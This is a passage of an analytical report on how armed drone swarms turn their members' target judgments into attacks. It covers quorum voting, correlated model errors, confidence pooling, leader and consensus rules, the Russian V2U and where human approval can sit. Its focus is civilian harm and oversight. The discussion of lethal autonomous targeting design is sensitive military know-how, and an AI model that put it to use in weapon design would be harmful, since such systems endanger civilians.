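Shared mistakes can also be rare and severe. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models voting software with a hidden state that is usually off but changes every voter's error rate at once when it is on. In the drones' case, one civilian object in a hundred, perhaps a tractor with a long boom, might look so much like a missile launcher that each drone is wrong about it nine times in ten. About ten of the 990 civilian objects would be like this, and the swarm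 would attack nearly all of them under the three-of-five rule and about six under unanimity. A test of single drones would hardly reveal the problem, because the average rate of mistakes about civilian objects would rise only from 5% to just under 6%.

### What a unanimous vote is worth

Common causes also change how much anyone should trust agreement. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses a police line-up in which every witness picks out the same suspect. If something about the procedure steers all the witnesses towards that person in one line-up in ten thousand, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses. It then declines, because each further agreeing witness makes it more likely that the line-up was biased. Ten unanimous witnesses provide less evidence of guilt than three.

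The drones show the same effect. If they share a reading in a fifth of cases, they vote five to nothing on about 6.5 military and 9.9 civilian objects per thousand, so an object with that vote is military only 40% of the time. They vote four to one on 2.6 military objects and 0.02 civilian ones, so an object with that vote is military 99% of the time. The dissenting vote shows that the drones were not all repeating one reading, so the other four votes are stronger evidence. The difference is this large only because the example assumes that either all the drones share a reading or none do. If four drones shared a reading and the fifth did not, its dissent would prove much less.

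Someone who sees only the votes can't tell a shared error from a shared success. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) make this point about panels of AI advisers in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. They calculate how often independent members should disagree, and treat less disagreement than that as a possible sign of dependence. Five independent drones that each recognize a target nine times in ten should be unanimous on only 59% of real targets. If the logs show them unanimous on 95%, they may be copying one another's errors. Easy targets or differences in skill could also explain the agreement, so the reviewer has to rule those out first.

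### Counting causes instead of drones

A reviewer can look for common causes before any flight. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) study software agents that vote on changes to computer systems. They propose counting the smallest number of faults that would together affect enough voters to authorize an action. If three of five voters read the same stale data feed and the quorum is three, that number is one. They prove that adding voters while keeping the quorum fixed can never raise it. Using different models doesn't raise it either if they all read the same corrupted feed.

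For the drones, this means listing everything that two or more members share, such as the recognition model, the library of target images, the camera type, the map of reported enemy positions and the last software update, and recording which members each item reaches. If any single item reaches *k* members, one fault could be enough for a wrongful attack. This count of the faults needed is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that a fault misleads every drone it reaches. It also depends on how complete the list is. He and Yu show that finding another shared source can only lower the count or leave it unchanged, so a manufacturer that searches less thoroughly may report a better figure.

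### Evidence that copies err together

In the invented example, the correlation between two drones' mistakes about civilian objects is exactly 0.2, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they always err together. Measured correlations between image-recognition networks are often much higher, so a reviewer may need to assume more shared error than the example does.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and tiny colour photographs. They wanted to know whether redundant networks could make it easier to prove that a self-driving car is safe. When both networks in a pair had the same training data, their errors correlated at 0.71 on letters and about 0.74 on photographs. Changing the architecture made almost no difference. Separate training data lowered the correlations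 to about 0.58 and 0.65, still about three times the level in the drone example.

Their work also gives a formula for two members. If each errs with a small probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both err is about ρp + p². Two drones with independent errors and an error rate of 0.05 would both be wrong about a civilian object one time in 400. At a correlation of 0.6, both would be wrong about one time in 32, so the second drone would remove less than half of the first one's mistakes. If all five drones shared a reading in 60% of cases, which gives the same correlation, the three-of-five rule and a unanimity rule would each produce about 30 false engagements in the thousand objects.

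Identical copies of a model shown the same images tend to make the same mistakes, which is close to the worst case for a rule that counts findings. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports on models that had to follow coloured paths through an image. Across three runs on the same images, each model largely succeeded and failed on the same ones. When two runs failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 74% of the time, although a great many wrong answers were possible. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of a language model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

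Different designs can share blind spots too:

- In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), ten models classified the pixels of a scene recorded in many wavelengths of light. All ten missed the same 1,779 pixels, mostly by confusing one class with another in the same direction.
- *HiBug2* (2025) compares the groups of images on which models did worst. For four object detectors, these groups overlapped by 86%, but for three image classifiers by only 31%.
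- *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that image networks agreed with one another in their errors more than human observers did, which makes them weaker as a group.

Using better models may not stop members from making the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of language models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time.

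*FailBench* (2026) tested thirteen models that judge from images whether a robot has completed a task and found, by contrast, that they mostly failed on different samples, with an average overlap of 0.28. But combining the three best models raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.78.

None of these experiments involved armed drones. Real drones have one advantage over copies that see the same image, because they look from different angles. Gottschalk and colleagues tested a simplified version of this by giving networks different views of three-dimensional digits. This reduced the correlation more than their other measures did, but not nearly enough to treat the networks as independent. A reviewer has good reason to assume that drones running the same model share many of their errors, and to ask the manufacturer for a measured correlation instead of accepting a figure that comes from multiplying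 individual error rates. Confirming the measured correlation takes many trials.

### The jury theorem

The belief that more voters make a better decision has a mathematical basis in a 1785 result by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. He considered a group that decides by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and members are right or wrong independently, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows through odd sizes, and the probability approaches certainty. Even if each member is right only 55% of the time, the majority in such a group will almost never be wrong if the group is large enough.

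Votes can be dependent even when no voter influences another, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people easily suppose otherwise. Five drones that never exchange a message still look through the same fog and use the same model, and either can make all of them wrong. Cutting the links between drones therefore removes only one source of dependence.

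Theorists have tried to repair the theorem by assuming that votes are independent once their common causes are fixed. In clear weather, with an ordinary truck in view, any remaining errors might be independent. But the repaired theorem also requires each member to be right more often than not in every set of circumstances, including misleading ones, which is rarely plausible. Each drone is right about the tractor with the long boom only one time in ten, so at least three of five drones are wrong about it 99% of the time, and adding drones would bring that figure closer to 100%. The theorem therefore implies that enlarging a swarm makes its majority more reliable on ordinary objects but less reliable on deceptive ones, which an enemy has good reason to use.

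Disagreement is normal in a group that meets Condorcet's conditions. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that among twenty independent members who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will be on each side in about 61% of cases, while the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. An operator watching such a swarm's votes will often see a split and should not take it for a malfunction.

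### Why a majority is a poor default

Even with independent errors, a bare majority is the best rule only in special circumstances. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority rule minimizes errors when both answers are equally likely beforehand. On the road in the example, only one object in a hundred is military. A three-to-two vote for "military" occurs for about 0.7 military objects and 1.1 civilian ones, so an object judged military by a bare majority is more likely to be civilian. A quorum of four gives the fewest total errors, but this total treats a missed target and a wrongful attack as equally bad, and few people would agree with that.

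Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) question majority rule more generally in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*. They note that Condorcet gives each member a single accuracy, whereas real decision-makers make two kinds of error, usually at different rates. An animal can flee when there is no predator or stay when there is one. They show that a large group can make both errors less often than its individual members only if the quorum, as a fraction of the group, lies between the rate at which a member wrongly votes yes and the rate at which it correctly votes yes. A majority works if one half falls in that range.

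For the five drones, the range is 0.05 to 0.9, which includes one half but excludes unanimity. A swarm of twenty such drones would unanimously recognize only 12% of real targets, and a larger swarm would recognize even fewer. A unanimity rule that seems cautious may therefore become useless as the swarm grows. Its users would then be tempted to lower the drones' thresholds until the rule worked.

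Suppose the designer instead sets a stricter threshold, so that each drone recognizes a real target only 40% of the time but mistakes a civilian object for a target only 1% of the time. A majority of five then finds just 32% of targets, fewer than a drone alone. A quorum of two finds 66% and wrongly attacks fewer than one civilian object in a thousand, a slightly lower rate than three of five achieved with the original drones. A reviewer who compared only the quorums would wrongly conclude that the quorum of two was more dangerous to civilians.

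Marshall and colleagues find that groups should typically use a quorum below one half when their target is rare or false alarms are especially harmful. This conclusion assumes that each member has already set its own threshold to suit those conditions, so that it rarely says yes and its yes is strong evidence. If a manufacturer has set the thresholds for some other purpose, such as finding as many vehicles as possible, the conclusion doesn't hold, and harmful false alarms call for a higher quorum. The analysis also assumes that members judge independently and have equal ability. Marshall and colleagues argue that sensory noise can make observers of the same event effectively independent. That may be true of animals, but it doesn't apply to errors caused by a fault in a model that all the drones carry.

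In *How honeybees can help swarm robots*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, Marshall complains that many robot swarms run on "heuristics that are ad hoc". The designer of an armed swarm should at least be able to state both of a member's error rates and explain why the quorum suits them. The best quorum also depends on the size of the group, according to a result by Nitzan and Paroush described in *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups*, so a quorum chosen for five drones may be wrong if only three survive.

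### Votes or scores

A vote discards information, since with a threshold of 0.80, a score of 0.81 counts as much as one of 0.99. The alternative is to pool the scores. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes weighting by confidence as the statistically optimal procedure under quite general assumptions.

The usual method converts each score *c* into log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), and adds them up. A score of 0.5 becomes zero, higher scores add to the total, and lower ones subtract from it. The five drones above the truck scored it 0.93, 0.88, 0.84, 0.71 and 0.55. Their log-odds add up to 7.3, which converts back to a pooled score of more than 0.999. The plain average of the same scores is 0.78. With a group threshold of 0.80, the swarm attacks if it adds log-odds but not if it averages scores, so a reader told only that "the swarm combines its members' confidence"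 can't know whether it would attack.

Adding gives a much more extreme result because it treats every score as new evidence. If three drones relay one image that the software scores at 0.80, adding produces 0.985 from a single observation. *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2026) uses copied views as a test. Because copies contain no new information, a sound method's answer should remain stable as they are added. A reviewer could ask for the same test on the swarm's software. Adding also assumes that the truck was initially as likely to be military as not. If the scores are well calibrated for an even mixture of military and non-military objects, but only one object in a hundred is military, correcting for this lowers the truck's pooled score from 0.999 to 0.94.

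Extreme scores cause the most serious problem. *Investigating the impact of background noise on collaborative decision-making* explains that log-odds grow without limit as a score approaches 0 or 1. If four drones score a vehicle at 0.20 and a fifth scores it at 0.9999, a vote classes the vehicle as safe by four to one, but pooling the log-odds gives 0.975. The one very confident drone overrules the other four, so a rule that appears to take every drone into account works like a leader rule. If the designer caps every score at 0.99, the pooled result drops to 0.28. The cap can matter more than the group threshold, so a reviewer should ask what the cap is.

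Very high confidence is a poor reason to trust a network's score. Gottschalk and colleagues found that the errors of paired networks had a correlation close to 1 on the images where the networks were most confident, compared with between 0.23 and 0.45 where they were least confident. Pooling scores therefore gives the most weight to the errors that the drones are most likely to share.

The same score may not mean the same thing when it comes from different drones. *Test-Time Collaborative Classification over Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) gives each agent a different view of one object, and warns that classifiers trained on different viewpoints may not produce scores on comparable scales. For example, a drone overhead that reports 0.90 might be right nine times in ten, while a drone at a low angle that reports the same score might be right seven times in ten.

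Pooling scores is better than voting when somebody has checked the scores against known outcomes, measured how much they depend on one another and limited extreme values. Otherwise, voting is safer, because each member gets only one vote, however badly calibrated its scores are.

### Three drones and two premises

So far the drones have answered one question, but an attack depends on several, and the order in which a swarm combines the answers can determine the outcome. In a simple example, three drones each report on two premises, "this is a military object" and "there are no civilians near it", and an attack is permissible only if both are true.

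| | Military object? | No civilians near? | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone B | Yes | No | No |
| Drone C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The drones accept each premise by two to one, so a swarm that votes on the premises and then draws the conclusion will attack. But only drone A accepts both premises. If each drone instead draws its own conclusion and the swarm then counts those conclusions, the same drones, with the same findings and the same majority rule, will hold their fire by two to one.

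The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this pattern in courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) retells their example, in which three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. A majority says yes to each question, but only one judge says yes to both and so finds the defendant liable. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) quotes Kornhauser and Sager's admission that they had no clear understanding of how a court should proceed.

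List and Pettit proved that no procedure, majority voting included, can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, give all members equal weight, apply the same rule to every proposition and still guarantee a consistent group judgment. A swarm's designer therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions, and usually does so by choosing whether the software combines members' judgments on the premises or on the conclusion.

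When an attack requires every premise to be true, voting on premises is less cautious than voting on conclusions. If a majority of drones accepts the conclusion, that same majority accepts each premise, so voting on premises permits every attack that voting on conclusions permits, and some others. With a third premise, such as "the object is inside the permitted area", each of three drones could reject a different one. All three would then conclude against attacking, but every premise would pass by two to one, so a swarm that votes on premises would attack.

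That seems a strong argument for combining conclusions, but it isn't decisive, because drones may each be good at different things. If drone A has the only thermal camera and drone C has the best view of the road, it makes sense to settle each premise separately, using the drone that can see it best. A majority vote is the wrong way to settle the second premise. Drone B may have reported civilians because only it could see behind the truck, and the other two drones' failure to see anyone doesn't show that its report was wrong.

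Suppose civilians are near, and each of three drones has a 70% chance of noticing them, independently of the others. A swarm that decides by majority will wrongly declare the area clear 22% of the time. If a single sighting is enough to block the attack, that error rate falls to less than 3%. The single-sighting rule abandons the requirement to treat every proposition alike, with good reason here. A reviewer should ask what quorum applies to each premise and to the final attack, and should run the two-to-one pattern through the software to check the result.

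### Proportionality

A finding of "no civilians near" does not cover everything the law requires to protect civilians. The rule of proportionality applies when civilians *are* near, and it requires someone to weigh harm against military advantage, which is a different kind of thing. Counting members' findings helps only if there is a fact for members to be right or wrong about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this a condition of every jury theorem, and notes that whether values can be correct in this sense is controversial.

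Even if proportionality has a correct answer, a vote on it would be of little use. The binomial formula needs an error rate, and nobody can measure one for "proportionate" by checking a drone's answers against known outcomes, as they can for "truck". The drones' cameras may show a bus behind the truck and perhaps how many people are in it, but they cannot show the military value of destroying the truck. That depends on the commander's plan, what the truck carries and whether a strike an hour later would achieve the same result. If a programmer supplied a number for that value, all five drones would use it, so their five votes would rely on one person's estimate.

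Members can usefully vote on some of the facts that go into the judgment, such as whether people are present, but the commander must still weigh those facts. If nobody looks at the bus before the attack, the commander must either decide before launch how much harm to civilians the truck could justify or forbid any attack with civilians in view.

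## Rules that follow a leader, negotiate agreement or arise from local behavior

In many swarms, one member may decide for the rest, the members may exchange messages until they agree, or the group's action may arise from each member's reactions to its neighbours. Unlike a counting rule, these methods have no quorum that a reviewer can look up and no moment when a count reaches it.

### Following a leader

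Under a leader rule, one drone decides for the whole group. A commander names the leader before launch, or the software picks one in flight. The leader's software scores an object, and if the score reaches the threshold, the leader signals the others by radio or by turning towards the object within their sight. The followers then join the attack without their own software having to confirm the target.

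At launch, people can foresee a good deal about a swarm that follows a leader, because the group has the same error rates as the leader. In the invented example of 1,000 objects, a leader that recognizes 90% of real targets and mistakes 5% of civilian objects for targets would miss one of the ten military objects and wrongly attack about 50 of the 990 civilian ones. In the same example, the three-of-five vote produced about one wrongful attack when the drones' errors were independent and about eleven when the drones shared some readings.

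Adding followers doesn't change the leader's 50 mistakes, but it increases the number of weapons released on each mistaken target. If all five drones strike whatever the leader picks, the swarm releases about 250 weapons on those 50 objects. Five drones that each acted alone would release the same number of weapons on civilian objects, but spread them over about 224 objects, usually one weapon each. An investigator who finds five hits on one tractor and none on similar tractors nearby therefore has some reason to suspect a leader's error. This pattern isn't proof, since five drones with the same faulty model could also produce it by voting.

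A designer can improve on these figures for the leader rule by putting the best sensor on the leader. If the leader mistook only 1% of civilian objects for targets, it would cause about ten wrongful attacks, roughly as many as the vote with shared readings. The rule also leaves a reviewer only one determination to examine. But an enemy has to deceive only one drone, and may be able to tell which one if the leader flies in front.

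Sometimes the leader is whichever drone finds something first. Rostec, a Russian state company, describes a group of Supercam drones that works this way, according to United24 Media. One drone finds a target and sends its coordinates to the others, an operator confirms, and several munitions strike at once. Rostec says one operator could control up to ten attack drones, but nobody outside the company has verified this. The first finder only nominates targets, and the operator authorizes force. But under this rule, anything that a single drone mistakes for a target is nominated. With the rates above, five independent drones would send the operator about 234 nominations per thousand objects, of which ten would be real. An operator who must reject 22 of every 23 nominations may eventually stop examining each one carefully.

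### The Russian V2U

The V2U, a small Russian attack drone with a warhead of about three kilograms, is an example of drones following one another, although the public evidence is thin. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), its first known combat use was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, and Russia has reportedly sent it out in groups of two to about half a dozen. The drones in a group have wings of different colours. Ukrainian military intelligence reports that the V2U's onboard software can independently search for and select targets.

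The Straits Times explains the colours as an order of attack. A red drone might take the highest-priority target, an orange one the next, and so on. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone takes over its target. A drone that loses sight of its predecessor may move ahead out of turn, and the drones behind it may follow.

Suppose four drones fly in the order red, orange, yellow, green, and smoke hides orange from yellow. Yellow's software may treat orange as gone and switch yellow to orange's target. Green follows yellow, so it switches to yellow's target. Two drones may then hit the second target while none hits the fourth, although every drone has followed its instructions. The planner could foresee the order at launch, but not the smoke. Someone watching from the ground couldn't easily tell this failure from a deliberate change of plan.

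On this account, the colours are part of a rule that allocates targets among the drones, while each drone's own software apparently determines whether an object is a target at all. A misled drone near the front could therefore disrupt the whole order of attack. No published account describes the part of the design that determines whether the misled drone could also make the others strike something their own software had rejected, so a reviewer would have to ask about it.

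Marking the order of attack is only one possible purpose of the paint. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, gave a more modest explanation, that the colours help the drones recognize one another and stay in formation. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* treats visual recognition between drones as an inference that fits the observed behaviour but nobody can confirm.

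The V2U's equipment also keeps changing, so any description of its rule needs a date. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no external communications. By February 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*, Beskrestnov had reported a V2U with a mesh modem, which relays data from drone to drone and allows control in real time. An operator could therefore perhaps have stopped an attack in July or February, but almost certainly not in November.

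In the best-known incident, in the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle, and then attacked. CSIS interprets this as group-level decision-making. Long War Journal suggests that the software may be unable to tell some civilian targets from military ones, or that its makers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because soldiers on both sides use them. Seven drones with the same model could all have made the same mistake without any leader, so the attack doesn't establish that a leader's mistake spread to six followers.

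Drones can also follow queue rules by exchanging messages instead of relying on sight. According to The Straits Times, Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion, lets drones communicate as they attack targets in priority order, so that if one is lost, another takes over its target. The operator selects the target. A drone that receives these messages doesn't have to guess from a camera image whether the drone before it is still flying, but it depends on a link that an enemy can jam.

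### Agreement by repeated exchange

Drones can also negotiate a decision without a central vote count. In the simplest method, each drone stores a current answer, which swarm engineers call its opinion, and signals it to nearby drones. It updates its opinion based on the signals it receives, sends out the new one, and repeats this until nearly all the drones agree. At launch, a person can know the update rule and the usual outcome, but not how long agreement will take or which drones will bring it about.

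The update rule determines how well the group copes with broken members. Robohub's *Robust distributed decision-making in robot swarms* (2017), by Michael Crosscombe of the University of Bristol, describes a test of this with 400 Kilobots, small, cheap robots that signal to one another from up to ten centimetres away. The robots moved at random and had to choose between option A, with a quality of 9, and option B, with a quality of 7. On average, 10% of them malfunctioned, adopting A or B at random whenever they should have updated.

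Crosscombe and his colleagues compared two update rules:

- In the *weighted voter model*, a robot signals its opinion for a time proportional to the option's quality, so A gets more airtime. It then picks one signalling neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's opinion.
- In the *three-valued model*, a robot can also be undecided. If it holds A and picks a neighbour signalling B, it becomes undecided instead of switching. An undecided robot adopts the first definite opinion it meets.

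With the three-valued model, all the working robots were signalling A after just over four minutes. The weighted voter model settled sooner, but on average fewer than 90% of the working robots signalled A.

A rough calculation explains the gap. In the voter model, a single random signal from a faulty robot converts a working one, which then spreads the wrong opinion. If the robots mixed perfectly, this would leave about 87% of the working robots on A, close to what the experiment found. In the three-valued model, a robot that holds A must receive B twice, with no A in between, before adopting it. Once the faulty robots are almost the only ones signalling B, about 4% of signals are wrong, so two in a row are wrong about once in 500 times.

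In an armed swarm, a result just below 90% would mean that more than one in ten working members was acting on the wrong answer. The three-valued model's extra delay seems worth accepting, at least where a few more seconds don't matter. But the faults in this experiment were random, and half of the faulty robots' choices were correct by luck. An enemy who controlled the same 40 robots would make them all signal B constantly.

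Repeated exchange is also hard to trace. A robot's final opinion may have passed through dozens of other robots, and unless each one logs which robot it copied and when, nobody can work out where an error started.

### Auctions

Auctions, another form of what Scharre calls coordination by consensus, are used mostly to divide up work. One member or a piece of shared software announces a task, such as searching a stretch of road. Each member calculates how much time or battery charge the task would take and sends that figure as its bid. The lowest bidder gets the task and accounts for it in its next bid.

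When drones bid for tasks one at a time, the result can depend on the order in which the tasks come up. Suppose drone A could search the north road in 4 minutes or the south road in 5, and drone B would need 5 minutes for the north road and 12 for the south. If the north road comes up first, A wins it with a bid of 4 and B is left with the south road, for a total of 16 minutes of flying. The opposite assignment would take 10. A person who knew the bidding rule could predict this in a small case, but could hardly do so for forty drones whose positions change every second.

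Failures usually leave a task with no drone or with more than one. If a message gets lost, two drones may both act as if they had won the same task, or neither may. A drone whose software underestimates what a task requires wins tasks that it can't complete.

The more serious danger in an armed swarm is that an ordinary auction treats every object on the target list as a valid target and only selects the drone that would use the fewest resources to attack it. A high bid means that the attack would use a lot of that drone's resources. A drone cannot use its bid to report that the object is an ambulance unless the designer has provided a way to refuse. The reviewer should therefore ask who or what puts objects on the list, and whether anything in the bidding can remove them.

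### Byzantine agreement

Stronger protocols are meant to work even if some members have *Byzantine* faults, which means they may do anything at all, including sending "attack" to some members and "hold" to others. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), which proposes such a protocol for robots, explains that designers plan for these faults even without an enemy in mind because a robot sending wrong observations because of a dirty sensor looks exactly like one sending them to mislead the group.

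Around 1980, the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement despite *f* Byzantine ones. A group with four Byzantine members therefore needs at least 13 members in total. The arithmetic is easiest to see in protocols that commit to a decision once enough members support it.

Four of the 13 members might stay silent, so the protocol can't require more than nine backers. Any two groups of nine share at least five members (9 + 9 − 13). At most four of those five are faulty, so at least one is sound. A sound member never backs two conflicting decisions, so the swarm can't commit to both "attack" and "hold". With only 12 members, the protocol could require at most eight backers, and two groups of eight might share only four members, all of them faulty. In general, with *n* members and up to *f* faulty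 ones, any two groups of *n* − *f* share at least *n* − 2*f* members, which must be more than *f*.

Five drones can therefore tolerate one Byzantine member, and three can tolerate none. Digital signatures reduce the number of drones required if messages arrive within a known time, but jamming can prevent that.

The theorem guarantees that sound members agree with one another, but not that they are right. If they all start with the same answer, the protocol must end with that answer, even if it is wrong. If thirteen drones share a model that mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher, the sound ones will all agree to attack the tractor. A manufacturer who advertises a "Byzantine fault-tolerant" swarm is promising protection against a few broken or captured drones, but not against a decoy that fools most of them.

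Some designs also track which members deserve trust. *Swarm Oracle* weights each robot's contribution by its past performance, without any outside authority. In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), robots that jointly train a model earn tokens according to how close their submissions are to the median of all submissions. With up to three malicious robots, the ranking rewarded the honest robots and penalized the malicious ones. With four, it no longer did so reliably, and with five or more, the malicious robots were likely to gain tokens. A reviewer should ask how many malicious robots it takes to defeat such a protection. Because this kind of ranking rewards agreement, a drone that correctly reported civilians while twelve others missed them would lose influence.

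Swarm members that negotiate may never reach a decision. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one member may stop working. Designers get around this with random choices or time limits. If they use a time limit, the swarm's rule includes what it does when the limit expires.

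Despite these limits, Byzantine protocols have an advantage for supervising a swarm, because the group commits to a decision at a definite step. A designer can require a person's approval at that step. If members sign their messages, the log also records which members backed the decision.

### Action without a moment of decision

Flocking birds turn together without following a leader, counting votes or committing to a choice. In a swarm built on the same principle, each drone repeatedly reads the positions and headings of its nearest neighbours, then adjusts its flight to avoid crowding them, match their direction and stay near them. Suppose its software also pulls it slightly towards anything that looks like a military vehicle. One drone turns a little towards a truck. Two neighbours match the turn, and their neighbours now see three drones turning. Within seconds, most of the group may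 be heading for the truck. If each drone is set to attack once it is close enough and its own score for the target is high enough, the drones begin attacking one at a time.

Nobody can say when this group decided to attack, because no message proposed an attack and no drone's memory contains the question of whether the group should make one.

Researchers have to set the end point of a trial themselves. In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025), 50 Kilobots started with 25 on each side, and a trial ended when 70% had held one opinion for a minute, or after 20 minutes. A threshold of 60% or 80% would have changed the recorded decision time.

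An emergent attack therefore has no natural point for human approval. The swarm never proposes an attack, so an operator must judge how many turning drones amount to one. By the time the pattern is obvious, the first drone may have struck. A designer can add a separate lock so that the drones cannot attack until a person agrees. Emergence would then settle only movement and allocation, and the lock would be the authorization rule.

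Failure may also become apparent late. Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making*, model a group in which a few members prefer one of two directions and the rest have no preference. They prove that the group settles into a stable compromise when the two directions are close. If the group is made up of two thinly connected clusters, the compromise can vanish suddenly at a particular level of conflict. Members without a preference slow the break-up, so the group still looks united for a while after compromise has become impossible. This is a mathematical model of headings, not a test of drones, but it gives reason to doubt that an operator could see a split coming on a screen.

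Watching a swarm doesn't reveal its rule. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) imagines six robots moving evenly around a circle. An observer can record every position and still not know whether the robots are chasing one another or each following a programmed path. The paper concludes that the process behind the behaviour makes a group a swarm, and that an observer's judgment depends on what the observer already knows. Analysts face this problem when they infer the V2U's rule from footage and the drones' paint, as do officials who attend a demonstration without seeing the software.

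### Whether anyone can bound emergent behaviour

Engineers and analysts disagree about whether emergent behaviour is controllable enough for a weapon. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) sets out the pessimistic case. In 2016, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that it is difficult to predict a group's behaviour from its members' rules, or to know beforehand whether its adaptations will help or harm a mission. Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses wrote of "an irreducible uncertainty" in how any change, however small, affects the whole swarm.

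Problems can arise from interactions between members, an operator's command that has unexpected effects, or surroundings the designers did not anticipate. Even in simulation, the same scenario can end very differently depending on how the swarm starts. Hälterlein concludes that neither a supervising operator nor limits programmed in advance can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks.

Supporters reply that people can manage a risk without eliminating it. Some state representatives at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have argued that use can be lawful even without an operator in the loop, if a person has defined the permitted types of target beforehand. Engineers also expect design and modelling methods to improve. Vega and Nowzari's classification partly supports them, because it places flocks under *weak* emergence, where the whole clearly arises from the parts although the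 interactions are hard to follow, and not under *strong* emergence, where nobody can reduce the whole to its parts. On this view, some of the surprise comes from ignorance and should shrink with study. The stability proof by Colombo and colleagues shows that mathematicians can sometimes establish firm limits, at least for a simple model under low conflict.

Much of this dispute comes from treating two kinds of limit as one. One kind applies to each drone separately. If every drone carries a working device that prevents it from releasing a weapon outside a certain area or after a certain time, no interaction among the drones can produce an attack outside those limits. We can know this without predicting how the swarm will behave, so the pessimists go too far if they mean that programmed limits achieve little.

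Those who doubt that such a swarm can be kept within limits have a stronger case when the limits apply to the whole group. Suppose each of five drones may attack once. The swarm can make at most five attacks, but all five could hit the same truck, parked beside a bus. One small warhead might leave the bus untouched where five would not, so a commander who considered only a single drone's attack would have underestimated the danger. To cap the number of drones per target, the drones must share a count, which local interaction was supposed to make unnecessary, or planners must divide the targets or the ground among them before launch.

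No limit of either kind improves the recognition software. A swarm that stays strictly inside its box can still attack a tractor there.

Emergent coordination is therefore hard to defend as the rule that permits force, though it is easy to defend for searching and keeping formation. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of the RAND Corporation, early advocates of military swarming, saw part of this problem. Hälterlein quotes them insisting that someone must retain "topsight", an overall view of the situation. Armies may not need emergent authorization. Robert Tollast of RUSI argues that focusing on collectively intelligent, fully autonomous swarms overlooks nearer-term gains, such as a salvo of drones that respond to threats automatically under one operator.

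### The rules compared

Few researchers have compared these rules under combat conditions. *King of the Hill* (2023), which tests command structures by setting two simulated swarms against each other, notes that these structures have been studied less than communication between swarm members. The ratings in the table are therefore based mostly on how each rule works. The table omits auctions because they assign tasks and don't normally authorize force. The counting row assumes a quorum of at least two.

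| Rule | Traceability | Speed | Robustness to loss | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Good, if the log keeps every determination | Fast, with one round of messages | Good while at least *k* members stay in contact | Good against one fooled member, poor against a shared fault |
| Leader | Best, with one determination to examine | Fastest | Poor, unless another member can take over | Poor, since one fooled member is enough |
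| Repeated exchange | Poor, since opinions pass through many members | Slow and variable | Good | Depends on the update rule; the three-valued model withstood 10% random faults |
| Byzantine agreement | Good, if members sign their messages | Slow, with several rounds of messages | Good while lost and faulty members together number no more than *f* | Good against up to *f* lying members, poor against a decoy that fools most of them |
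| Local interaction | Worst, with no decision to find | Quick to react, unpredictable in reaching a common action | Best, since no member is essential | Uncertain, since a false cue may die out or spread |

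## Choosing where human judgment sits

Whether a swarm decides by a counting, leader, negotiated or emergent rule, people can take part in the decision at several points, from when an engineer sets a threshold to just before a weapon strikes. The people at each point know different things and answer different questions.

### The possible places

The table lists the places in order of time.

| Place | What the person knows | What the person judges | What is left to the machines |
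|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the thresholds and the composition rule | Test results, but nothing about this road or this truck | How many mistakes of each kind are acceptable in general | Every particular case |
| Setting mission parameters | The plan, and intelligence about the area | Whether attacks on this type of object are acceptable in this area and period | Whether an object is of that type, which one to attack, and when |
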